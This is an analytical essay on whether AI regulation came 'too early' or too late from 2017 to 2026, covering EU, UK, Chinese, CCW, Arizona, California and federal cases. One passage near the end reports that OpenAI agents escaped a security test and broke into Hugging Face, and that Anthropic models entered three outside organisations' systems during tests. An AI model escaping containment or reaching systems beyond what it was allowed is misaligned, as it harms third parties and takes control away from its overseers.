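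The decision was up to the Commission, which replied that spring that liability needed examination but did not propose the directive. It spent the next three years consulting. In April 2018 it published an AI strategy, and a year later its appointed expert group issued voluntary ethics guidelines for companies. Before taking office as Commission president, Ursula von der Leyen promised AI legislation within her first 100 days. In a February 2020 white paper, the Commission asked what requirements high-risk AI should have to meet. In April 2021, more than four years after the Parliament's request, it proposed the bill that became the EU AI Act.

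In April 2018 a committee of the House of Lords, the unelected chamber of the British parliament, opposed "blanket" AI regulation. According to the law firm Cooley (2018), the committee considered such regulation inappropriate "at least at this time" and thought each sector's regulators were best placed to judge what the sector needed. The committee also saw no need for a new AI regulator, according to *Artificial Intelligence in the UK* by the law firm Bird & Bird.

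The committee's reason does not explain its words about timing, because a medicines regulator will still know more about medicine in ten years than an AI regulator would. The Lords may have added those words to avoid committing themselves forever, and they did ask the government to look for gaps in existing rules. Lord Holmes, who sat on the committee, later called the government's light-touch approach "well intentioned but wrong". He was criticising later policy, though, and that criticism is consistent with thinking the committee was right in 2018.

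### China's timetable

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, dated its national AI plan 8 July 2017, a week before Ducey spoke, and published it on 20 July. The plan was mostly about industry. It aimed to make China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than a trillion yuan. It also set a schedule for rules, starting with the first ethical norms and regulations in some areas by 2020. By 2025 China was to have the beginnings of a system of AI laws and the ability to assess and control the safety of AI systems. A more complete system was due by 2030.

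In 2017 the State Council's planners set a date for having AI laws, even though they could not have known what AI would do by 2025. Krzanich and Ducey had not said what would end their waiting. But a ministry can meet a deadline by publishing something vague. In June 2019 a government-appointed committee issued eight principles for responsible AI, which was arguably enough to meet the 2020 target for ethical norms.

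The plan also weakens the argument, which Ford and Etzioni both made that summer, that restricting AI would let China get ahead. The Chinese government meant to compete as hard as it could while also writing laws. That does not prove American rules would have been harmless, since Chinese rules could be lighter or mainly serve political control, and the plan is no guide to how strictly officials will enforce them.

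### Weapons that did not yet exist

Diplomats discussing autonomous weapons made the "too early" objection more often and more openly than anyone else. They met in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose members can add protocols that ban or restrict a type of weapon. The treaty had 125 member states at the end of 2017, according to Davis and Verbruggen's *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*. Members decide by consensus, so a few governments can block everyone else.

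In April 2015, more than two years before Ducey's remark, the US delegate Michael Meier said it was "premature" to determine where the talks should lead, and that states should concentrate on understanding the subject (Meier (2015), in *U.S. Opening Statement at the CCW Informal Meeting of Experts*). A year later he repeated that view and suggested that states could instead write a non-binding document on good ways to review a new weapon before using it (Meier (2016), in *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW*).

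Meier also described an existing Pentagon directive that required anyone who wanted to develop an autonomous weapon to get approval from senior officials and meet extra technical requirements designed to prevent unintended attacks. He stressed that the directive neither encouraged nor prohibited such weapons. It was still proactive regulation, because by his own account the weapons did not yet exist. The United States thought it could regulate these weapons at home before they existed, but that it was premature to make binding commitments to other countries.

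Meier also insisted that the talks covered only future weapons. He excluded anything already in service, including missile-defence systems such as Patriot and Aegis, which can work with a good deal of autonomy. This makes the objection that a ban is premature very hard to answer, because it applies for as long as a weapon is in development, and once an army has the weapon, the talks no longer cover it.

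Eighty-six countries attended the first formal meeting, held on 13–17 November 2017. Davis and Verbruggen record these positions, as does Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2018) for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

| State or group | Position in November 2017 |
|---|---|
| United States, United Kingdom | "Too early" to support a ban |
| Israel | Move carefully and in small steps, given the weapons' "futuristic nature" |
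| France, Germany | A ban is premature, but agree a political declaration and a code of conduct |
| Russia | No ban or other action |
| Non-Aligned Movement (over 100 states) | Negotiate new binding law |
| 22 individual states, including Brazil, Iraq and Uganda | Ban the weapons |

France and Germany differed from the others who thought a ban premature in wanting to do something else in the meantime. Wareham concluded from the Non-Aligned Movement's statement that most states now wanted to move swiftly to new law. As a campaigner she had reason to read it that way, and some members of a bloc may be reluctant despite its joint statement. Davis and Verbruggen, who were not campaigning, still found that a majority wanted to begin work on concrete political and legal responses.

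Russia gave the fullest reasons. In a statement quoted in Defense One's *Russia to the United Nations* (2017), it called "the lack of working samples" the main problem in the discussion and said humanity's understanding of such weapons was "rather approximate". Its officials also warned that restrictions could hold back civilian technology. The weapons analyst Paul Scharre told Defense One that Russia's position was "a bit incongruous", since Russian companies were claiming to develop such weapons. Kalashnikov was already marketing weapons that it said could choose targets and fire. The Russian Federation (2018) repeated the argument and called the talks "divorced from reality".

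Russia's worry about civilian technology got little support from the experts who addressed the meeting. Those on the technical panel agreed that a ban would be unlikely to interfere with peaceful uses of AI, and a speaker from DeepMind said his company supported one. The lack of working samples is also a weak reason to oppose a ban, since states had used the same treaty in 1995 to ban blinding laser weapons pre-emptively. A better reason for caution is that autonomy comes in degrees and delegates could not agree on where to draw the line, whereas a laser built to blind people is fairly easy to recognise.

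Delegates also made little progress on definitions. Participants complained to Defense One that the chairman, the Indian ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill, had cut off delegates who came ready to discuss them, and that this suited Russia. Davis and Verbruggen attributed his approach to a wish to avoid a deadlock that had blocked progress at earlier meetings. Some of the delay was unrelated to opinions about AI. An earlier session, planned for that April and then for August, did not take place because members had not paid their dues. Brazil, which had paid nothing since 2010, owed most of the money. It settled its debts later in the year and then called for a ban.

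The group agreed that the laws of war apply fully to lethal autonomous weapons and that its work should not hamper civilian research, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS finalises report*. The members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) then gave the group ten more days of meetings in 2018, as recorded in CCW High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2017). By the end of 2019 the members had adopted eleven guiding principles, which are not legally binding.

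### Agreement and influence

Ducey's objection was already common in government when he made it. American officials had published their own versions, about weapons in 2015 and about AI in general in 2016. No official document seems to cite him, so there is no reason to think his remark changed policy. Musk had little more influence, as diplomats in Geneva agreed only to keep talking three months after the open letter he had signed about autonomous weapons.

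The best evidence that an argument influenced policy is an official crediting the person who made it, or a text changing after somebody asks for the change. Finding the argument in an official text is not enough. The Mercatus Center's comment to the White House in 2016 shows how hard influence can be to establish. It urged "permissionless innovation" because AI was at a "nascent stage", and four months later officials reported that commenters thought broad regulation inadvisable. But 160 others had also commented, and the officials recommended adapting existing rules, which is milder than what Mercatus wanted. The Trump administration's guidance of 2020 is closer to Mercatus's position. But Trump had already ordered agencies in January 2017 to find two regulations to repeal for every new one, so his officials would probably have been wary of rules without Mercatus's comment.

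Citations can also be misleading evidence of influence. The Stanford panel, whose members included Brooks and Etzioni (Stone, Brooks and colleagues 2016, *Guidelines for the Future*), had argued against stricter regulation. Officials cited the panel in the White House report of 2016, but the citation refers to its appendix on the history of AI. Cooley stated that the House of Lords committee had adopted evidence the firm submitted. This is a direct claim of influence, but it comes from the firm itself and concerns the wider legal framework, not the decision against blanket regulation.

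In two cases the sequence of events is more convincing. New York's council removed the duty to publish source code after city officials had testified against it. AV START had unanimous support in committee until opponents organised against it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had written to the committee's leaders in support of that bill, arguing that regulatory barriers could hold back self-driving cars. The clearest effect of lobbying on any national bill discussed here was therefore a defeat for the side that wanted fewer barriers. Even this is not certain, because a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in the same month as the senators' letter, and the death may have done as much as the lobbying to stop the bill.

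The public's wishes do not seem to have had much influence either. In April 2017, 71% of Americans supported national regulation of AI, but by the end of 2020 no law provided it. The mismatch may be smaller than it looks, because any respondents who wanted only drones and medical software to be regulated already had that. The "careful management" that 88% of Europeans wanted is consistent with both the Parliament's resolution and the Commission's refusal to act on it.

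The comparison is fairer for self-driving cars, because the public and Congress considered the same question within four months of each other. In May 2017, 87% of Americans told Pew that a driverless vehicle should have a person in the driver's seat who could take over. The exemptions in the House bill would have let manufacturers sell tens of thousands of cars without a steering wheel. The House passed the bill by voice vote, so individual members' votes were not recorded.

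## Cases that tested waiting and acting early

In March 2018, six months after the House passed its bill, a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, the state whose governor had told Musk that governments should understand a technology before regulating it. Other governments have since tried acting early. The European Union drafted an AI law before chatbots were in wide use, and California's legislature passed a bill about models more powerful than any then on the market. The US federal government began collecting information about the largest AI systems under one president and stopped under the next. These cases provide some evidence on claims that people in 2017 could only assert, though they are not controlled experiments.

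### Self-driving cars in Arizona

Ducey had been following his own advice on self-driving cars since August 2015, when he signed an executive order that let companies operate them with or without a person inside. The only condition on how the cars drove was that somebody, in the car or elsewhere, should direct them if necessary, according to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Companies did not have to apply for permission. In December 2016 California revoked the registrations of Uber's test cars because the company had refused to get a permit, and Uber took the cars to Arizona. Ducey welcomed Uber "with open arms and wide open roads", according to Gizmodo Australia (2018).

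Ducey's order also set up an oversight committee, so Arizona could have used the tests to learn about the technology. The committee met twice. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, one of its representatives told investigators that the committee thought many other states' laws "stifled innovation and did not substantially increase safety". Neither the committee nor the state's transport and public safety departments had collected any information from the companies to monitor their safety.

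On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. According to the NTSB's reconstruction from the car's data, the sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist, and discarded her earlier positions each time it changed the classification, so it never predicted that she was crossing. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent, but Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for a second in case of a false alarm, and not to brake hard merely to soften a crash it could no longer avoid. The operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone, looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

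Investigators found that the probable cause was the operator's distraction. They also blamed Uber's weak safety culture, noting that the company had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking during tests and cut the operators in each car from two to one. They cited two further factors, Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and the Arizona transportation department's "insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing".

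Uber's crash in Arizona is evidence against the claim that nobody yet knew the harms. Uber had trained its operators for pedestrians who cross in the middle of a road, and its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. It was also possible to say what a rule would require, since California had regulated such tests since 2014. After the crash, the NTSB recommended that Arizona require companies to submit a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators, and that the state have experts review the plan before allowing any tests.

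The case also casts doubt on the assumption that people who wait will know more. Uber learned a good deal from its tests, but the state never asked for that information and so learned almost nothing.

Ducey suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash, calling it "an unquestionable failure" to put public safety first. Fortune (2018) noted that Uber had already halted its tests everywhere. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks, which roughly fit Congressman Olson's expectation that lawsuits would deal with the occasional mistake. But by November 2019 Arizona still had not changed its rules, and another company could have run the same kind of test. In Pennsylvania, by contrast, transport officials told investigators that the crash had significantly influenced the guidance they published in July 2018, and by late 2019 all six companies testing there had two operators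 in every car.

One death is not enough to show that light regulation leads to more deaths. California's rules might not have prevented the crash. They required operators to be trained and to watch the road, but Uber's operator had been trained and was already supposed to be watching. The NTSB admitted that no comprehensive study had measured whether any state's rules made testing safer. It also noted the criticism that California's requirement to report how often the automation disengages may tempt companies to leave it in control when it is performing poorly.

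Arizona's openness also had benefits. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix in 2020, and its own researchers have since reported that its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. Stricter rules might have delayed the service. However, AZPM, an Arizona public broadcaster, reported that the crash forced other companies to slow their programmes. Estimates of the lives lost when regulation delays driverless cars leave out delays like these, caused by a fatal crash under light rules.

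These cases settle little about existential risk. Arizona could stop Uber's tests after one death and choose new rules if it wished. People who fear losing control of AI believe it would be too late to stop the systems or change the rules after a disaster.

### The EU AI Act

The European Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI by its intended use. It would have banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments. Developers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses borrowers, would have had to manage risks, check their data, keep records and let people oversee the system. Developers of most other AI would have had few or no new duties.

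This scheme suited programs built for one task, but the same language model can write a poem, assess a job application or explain a chemical reaction, and its developer may not know how customers will use it. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the Parliament and the Council were still debating the bill. The original text would have required a chatbot's developer to do little more than make sure people knew they were talking to a machine.

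That is a good example of the wrong guesses that opponents of early regulation warn about, but some of the relevant facts were already available. OpenAI had released GPT-3, an earlier language model, ten months before the Commission published its proposal. The officials could have known about such models but did not see how important they would become, and they might have made the same mistake if they had waited another year.

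Legislators filled the gap before the law passed. National governments added general-purpose AI to the Council's version in December 2022, after more than a year of discussion, and the Parliament added its own duties in June 2023. France, Germany and Italy resisted that autumn, partly to protect their own AI companies. Under the final law, adopted in 2024, anyone who offers a general-purpose model must document it. Developers of the most capable models must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a measurable limit much like those Scherer had suggested in 2016. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law.

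| | High-risk uses | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| First in a main draft | April 2021 | December 2022 |
| Duties were first due | August 2026 | August 2025 |
| Duties begin | December 2027 | August 2025 |
| Time from draft to duties | 6 years 8 months | 2 years 8 months |

The duties that legislators thought of later took effect much sooner, partly because legislators could attach them to a bill already in progress. This supports the claim that starting early can shorten the lag for rules nobody has yet thought of. But the shorter lag also depended on luck, because if the EU had adopted the law early in 2022, it would have needed a new proposal and another round of negotiations to cover ChatGPT.

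The EU postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026, moving those for AI inside products such as medical devices and machinery to August 2028. The Commission had proposed a delay in November 2025, when the technical standards companies were supposed to follow were not ready. Dozens of European chief executives had also asked for a pause, arguing that the rules would make Europe less competitive.

Musk had called regulations immortal, yet EU legislators postponed a major set of duties before anyone had to obey them. Opponents of early rules can fairly answer that the EU passed those duties before anyone had worked out how to comply, so companies spent money preparing for a date that moved. Supporters have reason to worry too, because an early rule offers little protection if governments delay it whenever it becomes inconvenient.

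As of December 2026, the high-risk duties do not yet apply, so nobody can say whether they prevent discrimination or how much they cost. The general-purpose duties have applied for little more than a year. Europe's shortage of large AI companies is not evidence against the law, because American internet companies were already far ahead when the Commission proposed it.

### California's SB 1047 and the state laws that followed

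In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener to regulate the most powerful future AI models. It covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 computing operations. No model on the market was publicly known to have used that much computation. The bill was meant to prevent disasters such as mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage from an attack on critical infrastructure. It would have required developers to write a safety plan before training, keep the ability to shut the model down completely and hire outside auditors.

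The bill was the kind of proactive regulation Musk had called for in 2017, and he supported it. It also met Brooks's challenge to name who would have to behave differently and how. OpenAI opposed it, arguing that rules on the most advanced AI should be national and that California's rules might drive developers away. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

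Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he called AI "a technology still in its infancy", language similar to that of Krzanich's 2017 speech. But he also agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action". His main objection was that the bill selected models by size and cost, though smaller ones might prove equally dangerous, and did not take into account whether a system was making important decisions or handling sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do and how they were developing.

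Newsom's message therefore combined several of the 2017 objections. Etzioni had wanted to regulate uses rather than the field, and Ducey had wanted more knowledge first. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman from Silicon Valley, complained that the bill relied on guidance that did not yet exist and concentrated on hypothetical dangers. Newsom refused to sign the bill but accepted that government should act before a disaster, which was a change from 2017.

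Unlike Ducey and Krzanich, Newsom also took steps to end the waiting. He asked experts to study the problem, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047. In June 2025 they recommended more openness from developers, incident reporting and protection for employees who raise concerns. Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which required companies to disclose their safety protocols and report critical incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026).

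The wait between SB 1047 and SB 53 is probably the best example of a short delay that worked. A named group had a definite task, and a law followed in 12 months with the support of Anthropic, which had been lukewarm about SB 1047. But SB 53 doesn't require audits or the ability to shut a model down. Someone who thought those were the important parts of SB 1047 would say that Newsom spent a year getting agreement on a weaker law. Because SB 1047 never took effect, nobody can compare the effects of the two.

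New York followed in December 2025, when its governor signed the RAISE Act, which also covers safety plans and incidents at the largest developers and takes effect in January 2027. Connecticut adopted a broad AI law in 2026 over the objections of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group. Utah State Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, withdrew a bill on safety protocols and incident reports earlier in 2026 but plans to reintroduce it, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

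In 2024 Colorado passed a law against discrimination by AI systems that make important decisions about people, then delayed its start. In May 2026, weeks before the law was due to take effect, Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement based mainly on notifying people. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, as saying that the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements". As in the EU, the fear that a bad early rule would last forever proved mistaken, and the rule's supporters had more to complain about than its opponents.

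xAI, Musk's own AI company, was among those who had sued over Colorado's original law. The lawsuit suggests that Musk's support for early regulation does not extend to every AI law. It is less of a reversal than it seems, though, since his argument to the governors was about the survival of civilisation and Colorado's law was about matters such as loans and jobs.

### Federal policy from 2023 to 2026

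The United States has come closest to the "insight" Musk wanted with an executive order that President Joe Biden signed in October 2023. It required companies training models with more than 10^26 operations to tell the government about their plans and the results of their safety tests. The Commerce Department drafted a detailed regulation but never finished it. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, though he would have found it harder to abolish an agency created by Congress.

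The following month, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry "just as it's taking off". That is a version of the "too early" objection, but the administration has since relied more on other arguments against regulation. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The ban would have made states wait until 2035 to regulate AI, however the technology developed.

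Trump then tried to limit state laws by executive order. In an order of 11 December 2025, he complained of a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" and told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, Broadband Breakfast reports. On 2 June 2026 he signed another order, on the security of advanced AI, asking agencies to arrange for developers to give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The arrangement is voluntary, and the order explicitly rules out using it as the basis for compulsory licences, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

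Within six weeks, there were real cases of AI acting outside its developers' control. On 11–13 July 2026, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during badly configured tests.

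These break-ins are a much smaller version of what Musk imagined, a share-trading program that hacks an airline's computers to reach its goal. They make it harder to call such behaviour science fiction, but they do not show that AI will escape control permanently, because the companies discovered and contained them.

It is also unclear whether an earlier law would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. Under Biden's order, officials would have received OpenAI's test results, but the order would not have made the test itself secure. SB 1047 would have required a way to shut the model down, but OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. California's SB 53 was already in force, but under it, losing control of a model is a reportable incident only if someone dies or is injured. The Los Angeles Times reports that Newsom's November 2026 plan calls for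 wider disclosure rules that would cover cases like this one. The legislators had anticipated the right kind of danger but defined it too narrowly, and they needed a real case to see the gap. This gives some support to learning before regulating, and equal support to passing a rule that can be improved.

Politicians reacted quickly once people inside the industry spoke up. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. At least 22 elected leaders called for legislation within 24 hours, according to *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (thinkbigpicture, 2026). Congressman Ro Khanna, a Democrat who represents Silicon Valley, wanted a federal agency like those for aircraft and nuclear power, and criminal penalties for releasing a model without certification, which Scherer's proposal would have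 left voluntary.

OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation on 9 September. Its position had changed before. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for an agency to license the most capable models. In 2024 the company opposed SB 1047, a state bill, and in May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". A company can consistently want national rules and oppose state ones, but Altman's two statements to the Senate are hard to reconcile, because licensing models is very nearly the same as approving them before release.

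The first result was another voluntary measure, an accord that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed with Trump on 29 September. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes its main commitments as voluntary steps, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, and says that Trump has encouraged "self-policing". Musk, who signed the accord, had said in 2017 that hardly anyone would trust aircraft makers to police themselves. He may have thought a weak agreement was better than none.

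Members of Congress introduced a stronger measure, the American AI Security Act, on 10 November. It would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to powerful models before release. According to MeriTalk, the review would last 30 days, with a possible 30 more, and developers would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before releasing the model. If the government missed its deadline, the company could release the model. This is close to the compulsory pause Musk described to the governors, with a time limit so that officials couldn't delay a product indefinitely.

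The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, is milder. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July. It covers developers of models above 10^26 operations and would stop states from adding their own duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that an earlier draft limited this restriction to three years. In November Trahan proposed changing the bill so that stricter state laws would survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not accepted the changes and that Trahan may proceed without him.

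By 4 December 2026, almost five months after the Hugging Face attack, Congress had not set binding rules for advanced AI. This is evidence for regulatory lag, but it doesn't show that Congress will never act. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Lau and colleagues cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Politicians could ignore the public's wish for AI rules with little risk in 2017, but doing so is now much riskier. Some of the voters in that poll, however, may have cared more about data centres near their homes than about the AI models running in them.

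### What opponents say now

At a conference in Washington on 1 December 2026, Fiefia debated state and federal AI laws with the privacy campaigner Alan Butler and Matt Schruers, who runs CCIA. Keith reports that all three agreed AI needs more oversight but disagreed about whether the states or the federal government should provide it. Schruers warned that companies would face contradictory duties, such as verifying users' ages without collecting the information needed to do so. He said "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective," but he wanted a single national approach.

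The trade group also estimated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the figure rests on the group's own assumptions. The estimate treats the laws only as slowing AI down and leaves out any harm they prevent.

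Trump gives different reasons, neither of which concerns how well officials understand the technology. He has dismissed fears about AI as a "hoax" and stressed competition with China, according to *Wes Moore forms bipartisan governors group on AI, citing federal inaction* (Sloan, 2026). The first reason resembles Olson's in 2017, and the second resembles Ford's.

| Speaker | Main reason against the rules in question | Would it weaken as AI matures? |
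|---|---|---|
| Krzanich, 2017 | AI is in its early stages | Yes, but he did not say when |
| Newsom, 2024 | AI is in its infancy | Yes |
| Newsom, 2024 | SB 1047 selects models by size, not use | No, but a different bill could fix it |
| Vance, 2025 | Rules could kill an industry as it takes off | Yes |
| Trump, 2026 | Competition with China | No |
| Schruers, 2026 | State laws conflict | No, but a national law could fix it |

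Prominent opponents of regulation now argue openly that it is too early less often than they did, though the argument has not disappeared. The reason may be that it is hard to describe products used by hundreds of millions of people as being in their "early stages". Most of today's opponents are not the people who said "too early" in 2017, so the change does not show that those people changed their minds or were insincere. Some who opposed rules then have left public life, including Ducey, who has been out of office since January 2023.

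Advocates of state regulation now also argue from timing. Fiefia objected to a three-year limit on state laws because it could keep states from responding to new risks. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said. If he is right, that speed also makes detailed rules harder to draft.

The new generation of legislators is also less satisfied with only studying AI. Lau and colleagues report that in November, House members from both parties launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write and advance bills and to respond quickly when AI systems malfunction. Delaney and Olson's caucus started in 2017 without a clear legislative agenda.

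The National Governors Association has moved furthest from the exchange in Providence. In October 2026 its chairman, Governor Wes Moore of Maryland, a Democrat, said that without federal leadership "the governors cannot just sit on our hands". On 22 November the association published AI principles that Moore had developed with three other governors, two of them Republicans (National Governors Association, *Governors Call for AI Action*, 2026). The principles would leave national risks to the federal government and let states protect their residents. They also call for independent safety reviews of advanced models and would require developers to report serious incidents (Stanciuc, *‘Humans must stay in control’*, 2026).

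Ducey's objection may partly survive even there. *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI* (2026), published by the conservative website Townhall, reproduces a social media post claiming that four governors acknowledged that government does not understand AI well enough to regulate it. The post quotes none of them, so the claim is weakly supported. If it is accurate, the governors shared Ducey's doubts about what government knows but still asked for safety reviews.
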